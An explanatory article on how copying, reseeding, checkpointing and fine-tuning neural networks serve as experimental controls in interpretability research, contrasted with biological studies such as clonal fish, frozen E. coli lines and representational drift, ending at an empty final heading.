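# Copies, random seeds and checkpoints as experimental controls in neural network interpretability

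## What experiments do neural networks allow that brains do not?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by adjusting them repeatedly until the program does well at a task such as labelling photographs or predicting the next word of a text. Interpretability researchers study what a trained network computes internally. They use many methods from neuroscience, such as recording from single units, looking for the stimuli that excite them, and disabling them to see how the network's behaviour changes. Unlike researchers who study animals, they can also copy their subject exactly, train it again from a different random start, save it at many points during training, or train a copy further and compare it with the original. How much they can conclude from a finding about one network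 depends a good deal on which of these comparisons they have made.

### Basic concepts

Researchers call the units of a neural network neurons, after the cells, though each one does only a simple calculation. It multiplies the outputs of neurons in the previous layer by numbers called weights and adds up the products. In many networks, it then passes on the total if this is positive and zero otherwise. The result for a particular input to the network is the neuron's activation. For example, if such a neuron has weights of 2 and −1, inputs of 3 and 4 give an activation of 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2, while inputs of 1 and 4 give a total of −2 and so an activation of 0. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the network computes new activations for every image or sentence.

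A training run is one complete execution of the training procedure, from random initial weights to a finished network. At each step the program feeds in a batch of examples, measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. The resulting network is called a model instance. Two laboratories can run the same code and finish with different weights, so it helps to distinguish the code from the instance. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but that the trained network has millions of weights. They think the code is far easier to understand than the trained network.

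Networks trained in the same way can still differ by chance, which the random seed controls. Computers produce "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting number, the seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence. In training, the seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Many methods for analysing networks also use random numbers, so "model seed" here means the seed used to train the network under study, and "tool seed" means the seed used by the analysis method.

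A checkpoint is a copy of a network's weights saved at one point during training. Fine-tuning means training a finished network further on other data, for instance to turn a general text predictor into an assistant. The original network is called the base model, and the result is called a fine-tuned variant.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a curve or a dog's ear. Sometimes a single neuron tracks a feature, but a direction often matches it better. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a direction as a linear combination of neurons in a layer, which is a weighted sum of their activations. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them, which together carry out an identifiable computation. *Zoom In* mainly studies InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. In one of its middle layers, a neuron responds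 to cars. Its weights make it fire when there are wheels at the bottom of its patch of the image and windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that respond mainly to dogs. *Zoom In* calls this superposition, and it is one reason why researchers look for directions as well as neurons.

### Olah's six advantages

Chris Olah, the lead author of *Zoom In*, compared interpretability with neuroscience in a short note, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (12 March 2021). He says he knows little about neuroscience and is struck by how much easier his own job is. He lists six advantages that interpretability researchers have over neuroscientists.

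In a neural network, a researcher can record every neuron's response to as many stimuli as she likes, without noise or fatigue, and can return later to find the same neurons unchanged. The interpretability researcher David Bau tells Mounk, in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, that recording a handful of neurons in a mouse takes five years, while recording billions of signals in a network takes a few minutes. The researcher also has the network's full wiring diagram and the strength of every connection. For brains, Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, describe two decades of dramatic progress in maps that resolve single synapses. A wiring diagram does not explain behaviour by itself, though. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, recall that biologists mapped all the neurons and connections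 of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, and still could not say from the map how its nervous system produces its behaviour. A network's weights have the same drawback. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) likens them to the compiled instructions of a computer program, which are complete but hard to read.

Olah's third advantage is that image classifiers reuse the same weights at every position in the picture, so there are far fewer distinct neurons to study. He counts about 1,000 in the early vision layers of InceptionV1, compared with some 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex. The fourth is feature visualisation, in which a program starts from random noise and adjusts the image until a chosen neuron responds strongly. Whatever appears in the image is there because it raised the activation, which helps researchers distinguish a neuron that detects dog heads from one that detects something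 that often appears with them. The fifth is that researchers can easily set, remove or replace an internal activation, or edit single weights, and see how the output changes.

The last item on the list is that everyone can study the exact same model. Neuroscientists can agree on a species, but each brain has different neurons. If one group reports an interesting cell, no other group can examine it, and the first group will soon lose it too, because probes have to come out, animals die, human subjects go home and neurons change over time. In contrast, Olah and his collaborators all know that neuron 4c:447 (number 447 in layer 4c) of "canonical InceptionV1" is a car detector. He says that when a colleague elsewhere posts pictures made with the network, he can tell by eye which neurons were used. The community has thousands of such "footholds", neurons that people understand fairly well and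 whose connections they know, and a newcomer can start from any of them.

Giving each neuron an address makes claims about it easy to check. OpenAI's public catalogue, Microscope, shows what excites each neuron in several vision networks, and its announcement used this same car detector, 4c:447, as an example. A researcher might propose that 4c:447 gets its input from a wheel detector, 4b:373, and a window detector, 4b:237, and anybody can then look up all three. The announcement also contains a joke about which of the five versions of InceptionV1 people are discussing. Models that share a name can have different weights, and a neuron's number identifies it only within one particular set of weights, so researchers need to use the same file.

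Researchers can also return to the same network years later with newer tools. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) re-examines the old network with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Neuron 4e:55 has been reinterpreted too. In 2020 Olah and colleagues used it as their standard example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things, namely cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and they denied that the images shared some subtle feature. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, their co-author Nick Cammarata now argues that cat faces and car fronts do share a pointed, V-shaped contour, and that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata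 defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of his examples still look mixed. The dispute is unresolved, but a sceptic can test either interpretation on the same neuron by showing it V-shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars.

### What the list leaves out

All six advantages Olah lists concern a single network after training. The list does not include retraining with a new seed, comparing checkpoints, or comparing a base model with its fine-tuned variant.

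He knew of the first of these ideas, because a year earlier he and his co-authors had reported that a couple of simple visual features appeared in several separately trained networks, though they called the evidence anecdotal. In October 2021 he came closer to the missing items in a rough note on his own site, *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021). He suggests there that studying several networks is like comparative anatomy, and that studying one network over the course of training is like developmental anatomy. He spends only two sentences on this and does not mention the fine-tuned pair.

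Olah returned to the general comparison in a 2026 keynote at Cosyne, an annual conference on computational and systems neuroscience. He asked for the talk not to be put on YouTube. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), an attendee's blog post, reports his argument that large language models are easier to study than the brain, and that if researchers cannot work out the models, they probably cannot work out the brain either. In support, the post adds that researchers can freeze and reset a model's weights and run far better controlled experiments than they can on a mouse, but this seems to be the blogger's own comment. The post does not report Olah discussing seeds, checkpoints or fine-tuned pairs.

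The same attendee accepted the technical point but still thought he had misjudged his audience, since many of them want to understand animals. Matthew Cobb, a historian of science, goes further in Quanta Magazine (2025), saying that nervous systems are wired nothing like artificial networks. Better controls give better evidence about networks, but they don't show whether that evidence applies to brains.

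### Four experimental designs

A little notation shows what each comparison controls. Write the result of a training run as

W = Train(A, D, H, s)

where A is the architecture (the layout of layers and connections), D the training data, H the settings, such as the number of steps and their size, and s the seed. W is the finished set of weights. The exact copy leaves W alone except for one deliberate change. The new seed replaces s. The checkpoint series follows the weights on their way to W, and the fine-tuned variant carries on from W with new data.

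| Design | What stays fixed | What varies | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy (same subject, one change) | The input and all the weights, apart from any the researcher edits | One neuron, activation or weight | Does this part contribute to this behaviour in this network? |
| New seed (a replicate) | Architecture, data and settings | Initial weights and order of the data | Does the finding recur when someone repeats the training run? |
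| Checkpoint series (one subject through development) | The whole training run, seed included | The amount of training so far | When does a feature or circuit form, and out of what? |
| Fine-tuned variant (a matched pair) | The base model's weights as the common starting point | Further training on other data | What did the further training change inside? |

The car detector illustrates all four. With an exact copy, the researcher sets 4c:447 to zero in one of two identical networks and shows both the same photograph. Every other weight is the same in both, so if only the untouched copy outputs "car", silencing the neuron caused the difference. There is no measurement noise to average out. (A language model that picks its words partly at random needs the same random draws in both copies.) Olah cites 2020 work by Hilton and colleagues, who disabled features in a game-playing network and so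 blinded it to one kind of enemy while leaving its other skills intact. The design is very good for causal questions, but its sample size is one network, however many photographs the researcher uses.

To find out whether the car detector comes from the training recipe or is an accident of one instance, the researcher has to train again with a new seed. The new network is like a second animal of the same strain, but with its upbringing held far more constant than any breeder could manage. Neuron 447 in the new network has no special relation to neuron 447 in the old one, so she must match neurons by what they respond to. She must also decide how much of the randomness to vary. One seed often governs both the initial weights and the order of the data, so she needs a separate seed for each to learn which matters.

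Comparing published networks is a less controlled test. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, which differ in architecture as well as random seed. A feature that appears in all four is robust, and Olah and colleagues took this as a hint of universality, the claim that separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits. If a feature had been missing from one of the networks, either the architecture or chance could have been the reason.

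Neurons keep their identity across a series of checkpoints. Unit 447 a tenth of the way through training is the same unit as at the end, with earlier weights, so a researcher can follow it from its random starting weights until it becomes a car detector. The website of *Network Dissection*, a method for labelling what single units respond to, describes units that, during training from scratch, change from detecting simple things such as "road" to detecting more complex ones such as "car". This is an example of what He and colleagues call developmental interpretability, which is research that draws conclusions from the training process. Its weakness is that one detector may form before another without causing it. A wheel detector that forms before the car detector might be something the car detector is built from, or might just be quicker to learn. To find out, the researcher can restart training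 from a checkpoint with the wheel detector disabled and see whether the car detector still forms. She will miss any changes that appear and disappear between two saved checkpoints.

A fine-tuned variant shares its base model's entire history until fine-tuning begins, so the two are more closely matched than networks trained from different seeds. Each neuron also keeps its number, but it may respond to something different after fine-tuning. *Network Dissection* describes a unit that detected dogs in a network trained to recognise objects and became a waterfall detector when the network was retrained to recognise scenes. A researcher therefore has to check whether a label from the base model still applies in the variant. Comparing only these two networks also can't show whether a difference comes from the new data or from the additional training. To separate these causes, the researcher needs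 a third network, another copy of the base model trained for the same number of extra steps on the original data.

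## How close does biology come to the same controls?

Biologists have something close to each of the four designs. They breed genetically identical animals, revive bacteria they froze years earlier, record from the same neurons for weeks, and compare the brains of different animals doing the same task. So the contrast in Olah's note is partly one of degree. But biologists still cannot copy a nervous system after it has learned something, return one to an earlier state, or measure the strength of every connection in one.

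### Genetically identical animals

The nearest thing to a copied brain is the brain of a clone. *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation* (Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues, 2021) describes the reconstructed brains of eight genetically identical *C. elegans* worms, raised in the same conditions and aged from newly hatched to adult. The team froze each worm, cut it into slices 30 to 50 nanometres thick, photographed the slices with an electron microscope and traced every neuron from one slice to the next. Three people independently marked the chemical synapses, the points where one cell passes a chemical signal to another, and the team kept only those that at least two people had marked.

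Witvliet and colleagues counted two cells as connected if at least one synapse joined them. About 43% of these connections varied from worm to worm, with no consistent trend as the worms aged. The variable connections were mostly weak, averaging 1.4 synapses in adults compared with 6.6 for the stable connections, so they accounted for only about 16% of all synapses. The mixture of ages does not explain the variation, because about half of the connections varied even when the team compared only adults (two of their own worms and one that other researchers had mapped in the 1980s). Tracing mistakes probably don't explain it either, because the variation depended on cell type. Connections from motor neurons to muscles varied least, and the outputs of modulatory neurons, which release their chemicals more diffusely, varied most.

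Two copies of a network file have no such differences. In the formula W = Train(A, D, H, s), cloning an animal fixes the genome and, as far as possible, the environment, but not the finished wiring W. Clones are therefore more like networks trained from different seeds than like copies of one network. A biologist also can't choose and repeat the accidents of an animal's development the way a programmer can choose and reuse a seed. In one respect the worms are easier to compare than retrained networks, because Witvliet and colleagues could identify the same neuron in all eight animals from its position and shape.

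Even this map is less complete than a readout of a neural network's weights. Witvliet and colleagues estimated the strength of a connection from the number and size of its synapses, and they left out gap junctions, which join cells electrically, because they could map these only partially. They also had to kill each worm to map it, so anyone relating a worm's wiring to its behaviour has to observe the behaviour first.

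Small differences in wiring might not affect what an animal does. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, studied behaviour directly in the Amazon molly, an all-female fish whose offspring are clones of their mother. The mothers were all sisters from one brood. On the day of birth, the researchers put each young fish into its own compartment of a standard tank, behind a sponge that let water through but kept the fish from seeing or touching each other. Seven weeks later, they measured how far each fish swam in five minutes in a bare circular arena. They repeated the test every other day until they had four measurements per fish.

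With several measurements per fish, they could separate lasting differences between fish from the variation of a single fish from day to day. The usual statistic is repeatability,

R = V_among / (V_among + V_within)

where V_among is the variance between individuals in their typical behaviour, and V_within is the variance of one individual's behaviour around what is typical for it. If clones raised alike behaved alike, R would be close to zero. Bierbach and colleagues found that it was roughly 0.3. They had also let some siblings live together for their first 7 or 28 days before separating them, and the fish in these groups differed from each other about as much as the isolated ones. The clones' behaviour even varied about as much as that of a related species that does not clone itself.

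Bierbach and colleagues could not identify the cause. The fish may have experienced slightly different temperatures, smells or food. They may also have differed in epigenetic marks, chemical changes that affect how genes are used without altering the genes themselves, or chance events may have made them develop differently. Later work points to causes that act before birth. *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments* (2023) notes that lasting differences in activity are already present on a molly's first day of life. It also notes that researchers have seen comparable individuality in genetically identical fruit flies, inbred mice and clonal aphids.

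In *Born This Way*, Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026) filmed 107 clonal mollies for 12 hours a day over their first four weeks. They split each brood between ordinary water and water containing chemical traces of a predator. These traces changed the fishes' average behaviour but not how much individuals differed. A fish's mother strongly influenced how fast it swam, but not how much time it spent near shelter. Because the mothers came from the same clonal line, their influence must have come from something other than genetic differences.

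Dividing a brood is similar to training two copies of a base model on different data, except that the mollies already differed at birth. Gallagher and colleagues therefore needed many fish in each condition to separate the predator's effect from these initial differences.

### Frozen bacteria as checkpoints

Bacteria come much closer to the checkpoint design. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) reports work with twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that Richard Lenski's laboratory grew from a single clone in 1988. The populations started out identical except for a harmless genetic marker that distinguished half of them from the rest. Blount's doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (2011), describes the routine. Every day the laboratory moves 1% of each population into fresh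 liquid, where it grows a hundredfold before the sugar runs out. Every 500 generations the laboratory freezes a sample, which stays viable more or less indefinitely. Researchers can thaw an ancestor and grow it in competition with its descendants, much as they might compare a base model with a fine-tuned variant.

The liquid also contains citrate, which *E. coli* cannot normally use as food when oxygen is present. Shortly before generation 31,500, bacteria that could use it appeared in one of the twelve populations. Blount considered whether the change needed only a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or whether earlier mutations in that population had made it possible. He could test this with the frozen samples, because citrate use should evolve more readily from later samples if earlier mutations mattered, and equally readily from any sample if they did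 not.

Blount therefore thawed bacteria from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. He found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor. If each cell counts as an independent trial, the ancestor evolves citrate use at a rate below about one in 2.8 trillion cells, with 95% confidence. He also found none among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 clones sampled during the first 15,000 generations. Clones from later samples were significantly more likely to evolve the ability, but still did so very rarely. Researchers have since identified the mutations that produced citrate use in 14 replays. In at least eight, the bacteria had gained extra copies of a stretch of DNA containing the gene for a citrate transporter, as the original population had.

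Blount also sequenced the genomes of 29 clones from the population. In the original event, a duplication had placed the transporter gene, which is normally inactive when oxygen is present, next to a genetic switch that is active in those conditions. Three lineages had coexisted for more than 10,000 generations before the event. All three contained bacteria that could evolve citrate use, but some lineages did so more readily than others, which suggests that several earlier mutations had made citrate use easier to evolve.

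The twelve populations also resemble twelve training runs with different seeds. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews many experiments of this kind and finds that replicate populations often resemble each other in overall fitness, less so in particular traits, and least in their mutations. All twelve of Lenski's populations evolved to grow faster than their ancestor, but only one had evolved citrate use after more than 65,000 generations. Researchers with only one population could not have known whether their result was typical.

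Replaying evolution from frozen bacteria is still less exact than restarting a training run from a checkpoint. A programmer can reuse the same random draws, which in principle repeats the original run, or use new ones to see what else could have happened. Thawed bacteria always undergo new mutations, so Blount could measure how the population's history had changed the odds of an outcome, but he could not rerun the original event.

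Freezing works so well for bacteria because everything these populations have gained through evolution is in their DNA, and each cell carries a complete copy. One surviving cell can found as many new populations as the experimenter wants. An animal stores much of what it learns in the connections between its neurons, and its offspring don't inherit those connections. A clone or a frozen embryo preserves the genome a brain grew from, but nothing the brain has learned. Even if an adult brain survived freezing, thawing it would give the researcher only one animal, with no second copy for a different experiment.

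The worm study also lacks real checkpoints. Each of its eight brains came from a different worm, as if a researcher had taken every checkpoint from a different training run. If a connection is missing in a young worm and present in an older one, it may have grown with age, or the two worms may differ for reasons unrelated to age. Witvliet and colleagues therefore had to look for trends across the whole series. They classed a connection as changing with development only if its number of synapses rose or fell consistently and at least fivefold. About 14% of adult connections met this test.

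### Recording the same neurons for weeks

Researchers can follow a single animal through time if they record its activity without mapping its wiring. Some now record from the same neurons in a mouse for a month or more, and have found that neurons often change what they respond to even when the animal's behaviour stays the same. Neuroscientists call this representational drift.

*Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (2026) describes the best-known example of drift, an experiment by Driscoll and colleagues. They recorded from the posterior parietal cortex of mice that had already learned to run a T-shaped maze almost perfectly. Over time, the places along the maze where individual neurons were most active shifted. A decoder (a program that extracts information from neural activity) trained on one day's recordings did progressively worse on recordings from more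 distant days. Others have found drift in the hippocampus and in several sensory areas. *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time* (2023) reports drift in people and describes it in the visual cortex of mice over periods from minutes to weeks. However, *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks* (2022) cites several studies as counterexamples.

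Drift makes it harder to use an animal as its own control. Suppose a researcher records a neuron, teaches the animal a new task, and then finds that the neuron responds to something else. The lesson may have changed the neuron, or it may have drifted. To tell which, she needs to know how much the neuron changes over the same number of days without the lesson. She would not have this problem with a trained network, because it does not drift. A mouse may also look at a familiar scene differently from one day to the next, and *Changes in perceptual sampling* argues that this accounts for part of the observed drift.

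A brain can preserve information while the activity of its individual neurons drifts, because the information may depend on many neurons together. Suppose a later part of the brain subtracts the activity of neuron B from that of neuron A. Activities of 3 and 1 give 2, and if they drift to 5 and 3, the result is still 2. *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift* (Keinath, Mosser and Brandon, 2022) reports a similar pattern in mice that explored enclosures of varying shape for more than a month. Activity in the hippocampus changed mostly in ways that did not affect the information about which enclosure the mouse was in, so a decoder could read that information consistently for weeks.

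Drift can also preserve the relations between patterns of activity while disrupting a fixed decoder. Suppose two neurons have activities (1, 0) at one place in a maze and (0, 1) at another, and later swap roles. The two patterns are as far apart as before, but a decoder based on the old roles now mistakes each place for the other. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* (2026) notes that earlier results from single brain regions fit this general kind of change, in which the geometry of the whole population stays the same although each neuron's tuning changes. A statement about a population may therefore remain true for longer than a statement about one of its neurons.

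### Different circuits with the same rhythm

Comparing animals raises a further difficulty, which researchers have studied closely in the stomatogastric ganglion, a small group of neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and their relatives. Some of these neurons produce the pyloric rhythm by firing bursts in a regular order. The model in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) reduces the circuit to three cells and seven inhibitory synapses.

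Recordings from different animals look much alike. According to *Inter-Animal Variability in Activity Phase Is Constrained by Synaptic Dynamics* (2022), cycle length differs substantially between animals, but each neuron fires at a similar point in the cycle. That point varies no more between animals than it does from one cycle to the next. This similarity does not by itself show that the circuits have similar settings.

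Models of the circuit show that very different parameters can produce the same rhythm. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) describes a collection of model circuits that all burst in the same order with similar timing. Each circuit has 15 adjustable parameters, and seven of these varied across more than 94% of the range the researchers allowed. The collection was too small for them to work out how a change in one parameter compensates for a change in another. Because the circuits are simulated, they show how much real circuits could differ while keeping the same rhythm, but not how much they do differ.

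Neuroscientists call this degeneracy, meaning that different arrangements of parts do the same job. It limits what researchers can learn by averaging across individuals. Suppose a rhythm is normal only when the strengths of two connections multiply to 12. One animal has strengths of 2 and 6, and another has 6 and 2, so both have normal rhythms. The average strengths are 4 and 4, which multiply to 16, so an animal with those strengths would not have a normal rhythm. Finding the rhythm in more animals makes it more certain that it is common to the species, but doesn't show that the animals produce it in the same way.

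*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022) points out that circuits with seemingly identical activity may react differently to a disturbance, so an intervention can reveal hidden differences between them. In a network of rhythmic cells, for instance, an experimenter can inject current into one cell and infer the connection strengths from how the other cells' timing shifts.

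### Matching activity across animals

Individuals whose wiring differs so much might also have quite different patterns of activity when they do the same thing. In *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*, Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023) tested this with recordings from the motor cortex of three monkeys that had spent months learning to move a handle from a central point to one of eight targets. The researchers could not match individual neurons between monkeys the way Witvliet and colleagues had between worms, so they compared patterns across each whole recorded population.

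Safaie and colleagues first reduced each recording to the ten patterns of joint activity that accounted for the most variation. They then used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sum of one monkey's patterns and the weighted sum of the other's that rise and fall together most closely. It then finds a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Because the method picks the best possible match, it finds some correlation even between unrelated recordings. They therefore also applied it to randomly chosen stretches of behaviour and to artificial data with the same general statistics as the recordings.

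Across 126 pairs of sessions, the correlations between monkeys were far higher than in these controls, and nearly as high as those between two sets of trials from the same monkey in the same session. After this alignment, a decoder trained to predict one monkey's hand movements worked almost as well on another monkey. The match was weaker among four mice that reached for and pulled a joystick, and their movements were also less uniform. Safaie and colleagues found similar agreement in the striatum, a much older part of the brain, and in the motor cortex while the monkeys were planning a movement they had not yet begun.

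These results are compatible with the crab circuit findings, because different wiring can produce the same activity. The ten patterns also accounted for only about 60% of the variation in each recording, so the monkeys may have differed considerably in the rest.

Safaie and colleagues tested whether the monkeys' brain activity matched simply because their arms made the same movements. They trained artificial networks on the reaching task from different random seeds, and penalised some of them for having internal activity like that of the others. The penalised networks still made nearly the same movements, but their activity matched much less well, so similar behaviour does not guarantee similar activity. Safaie and colleagues attribute the match between animals to the way a species' genes constrain the development of its brain circuits. The experiment shows that other solutions exist, but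 not that genes keep monkeys from using them. The monkeys' similar arms and training may also have contributed to the match.

The researchers could look for the cause in the networks' weights. The more a network's activity departed from the usual pattern, the more varied its weight changes were during training. They could not do the same for the monkeys. In the reaching task, the electrodes recorded 54 to 345 neurons or small groups of neurons per session, and the researchers measured none of the connections between them.

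## What does an exact copy of a network make possible?

An exact copy lets a researcher run both arms of an experiment on the same network, as in the earlier example of silencing the car detector in one of two identical networks. She rarely needs two files, because she can load one set of weights and run it twice on the same input, first normally and then with one change. Any difference in output must come from that change. She can set an activation to zero or replace it with another value.

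### Replacing one activation

The replacement value usually comes from the same network's response to a different input. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) calls this an interchange intervention and credits it to work by Geiger and colleagues from 2020. Many researchers call it activation patching. The input under study is the base, and the input that supplies the replacement value is the source. *PLOT* (2026) defines the output in roughly this way:

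y = N(x_b; do(s ← s(x_s)))

Here N is the network, x_b the base input, x_s the source input, and s the neuron, layer or other site that the researcher changes. The network processes the base input as usual until it reaches s. The program then replaces the value at s with the value s had when the network processed the source input, and the network uses the new value to compute everything downstream.

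*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of intervention to explain how the language model GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head is a component that takes information from earlier tokens and adds it to the network's representation of the current one.

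The network gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Wang and colleagues subtracted the logit of the wrong name from that of the right name. This difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size means the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of the sentences.

To find out whether a particular head contributes to this, a researcher can proceed as follows:

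1. Run the network on the base sentence and record the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
2. Run it on a source sentence with the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". Save the output of every head. No name appears twice, so these outputs contain no clue that would favour "Mary" over "John".
3. Run the base sentence again, but replace one head's output at the last token with the saved value, and let the network finish.
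4. Compare the two logit differences. If the difference falls, the head was raising "Mary" relative to "John". If it grows, the head was doing the opposite.
5. Undo the change, and repeat with other heads and other sentences.

Wang and colleagues used a more selective version called path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes through the network. In their first search, they kept the other attention heads from reacting to the change, to measure only each head's direct effect on the answer. Replacing heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer number comes first) lowered the logit difference sharply. These heads attend mainly to the correct name and copy it to the output. Working backwards, they found four heads that steer these heads away from the repeated name, and others that detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 heads. Roughly, it finds the names, discards the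 one that appears twice and outputs the one that remains.

The choice of source sentence determines what the experiment tests. The heads that detect the second "John" could pass on the name itself or the position where it first appeared. To find out which, Wang and colleagues took replacement activations from sentences that changed only the name or only the position. Changing only the position had at least 88% of the effect of patching the four steering heads directly. Changing only the name had less than 8% of that effect, so these heads mainly pass on the position.

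### What an animal experiment cannot match

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells a joke by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik about how a biologist would study a radio. The biologist gets a hundred radios, cuts one transistor out of each, and checks whether a buzz is statistically significant. A researcher who could copy the radio would need only one, because she could restore the transistor after each test.

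A network with fixed weights starts each run in the same state, however many sentences it has already processed, so a researcher can test the same sentence with and without an intervention as often as she likes. An animal with a brain lesion, by contrast, doesn't return to its earlier state. Its other brain regions may take over some of the lost function, and it learns from each trial, so the order of the trials can affect the results. Neuroscientists can silence some cells temporarily instead of destroying them, but the animal still carries its experience into the next trial.

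Networks can still compensate for damage within a single run. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that copy the correct name, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, which they call backup name movers, compensated. These heads computed something different because they received altered activations, not because they had learned, since the weights stayed the same. Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network so that it does not come to depend on any one of them. Because of this compensation, a researcher can't conclude that a part normally does little just because removing it has a small effect.

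A researcher can remove several parts at once to look for backups, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only some of them. They removed the same heads from their circuit and from the whole network, then checked whether the two still behaved alike. With nothing removed, the circuit achieved 87% of the network's logit difference. The two remained similar for most of the subsets tested, but a search for the worst cases found subsets where their logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart, so the circuit leaves out something the network uses.

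### A specimen that many laboratories share

Anyone can download GPT-2 small and repeat these experiments on the same network. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returned to that network and task more than three years later, partly so that its findings could be compared with earlier ones. It reports that the network answered 79.7% of its prompts correctly, which looks much worse than the 99.3% in the original study. The gap probably comes from the scoring, because Wang and colleagues checked only whether the right name was more probable than the wrong one. The right name's average probability was just 49%, so a third word could still have been the most probable. Researchers need only compare the two studies' prompts and scoring rules to explain the gap, whereas if two laboratories had studied different animals, differences between the animals might also have explained it.

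A widely studied network also becomes less useful as a test. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which the language model GPT-5 describes the circuit and lists the "canonical heads" from published work. The answer wrongly attributes the original study to Anthropic instead of researchers at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. Anyone who tests an AI agent by asking it to discover this circuit therefore has to check whether the agent ran experiments or just repeated published findings.

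The larger drawback is that a literature can end up describing a single network. Wang and colleagues compare GPT-2 small to a model organism, a species that biologists study closely because it teaches them about others. But fruit fly biologists study many flies, and the published GPT-2 small is more like a single fly that every laboratory shares. The thousands of neurons that researchers have examined in InceptionV1 likewise belong to one set of weights. Experiments on the published GPT-2 small alone cannot show whether its circuit recurs in other instances. If dropout did cause the backup heads, networks trained without it may not have them. In a preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found that only a few heads directly affected the answer, but some of these did not attend to the two names, so their behaviour seemed more complex.

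### Testing neuroscience's own methods

Researchers can also use copyable systems to test whether the methods of neuroscience work. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried several of these methods on the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers. Engineers already know how the chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check each result against that knowledge. They used a simulation of the chip's 3,510 transistors as it started up three video games.

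In one experiment, Jonas and Kording removed a chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game. These transistors perform simple functions, such as addition, that are not specific to any game, so Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that the chip contains a "Donkey Kong transistor".

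Jonas and Kording's lesions were cleaner than any in an animal, so poor experimental control does not explain why they learned so little from them. Starting a game involves many functions at once, and when a lesion prevents the game from starting, researchers can't tell which function failed. Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more from lesions if the processor had performed a single mathematical operation repeatedly. Wang and colleagues similarly isolated a function by changing only the position of a name.

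Recording from the chip was also misleading. The activity of some transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the most recent pixel, although Jonas and Kording knew that the examples they showed had no direct role in setting that brightness. A method that looks for patterns across all the transistors recovered the chip's clock signal and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but it did not explain how the chip processes information.

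Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain is not a processor, but see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes artificial networks as a more brain-like test system. They learn their tasks, and their units combine weighted inputs much as neurons do. Lindsay considers it an advantage that nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, because a researcher who already knows the answer may read it into her results.

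When the correct answer isn't known, the researcher has to check a method's findings with an intervention. Lindsay's example is a network that recognises handwritten digits despite several kinds of visual noise. If a method has correctly separated the patterns of activity that represent the noise from those that represent the digit, removing the noise patterns should improve recognition. Lindsay would grade each method by what it produces: no interpretable result, a vague intuition, an insight precise enough to suggest an experiment, or an insight that the experiment confirms. She wants researchers to choose the methods and networks in advance and report every result, so that failures stay on record.

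Lindsay's paper proposes these tests but doesn't carry them out. It cites earlier studies of artificial networks in which the selectivity of single units mattered much less for performance than neuroscientists tend to assume, and was sometimes associated with worse performance. Artificial networks can't easily test methods that study how random variation is shared between neurons, because most of these networks have no such variation unless a researcher adds it.

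### When the same network gives different outputs

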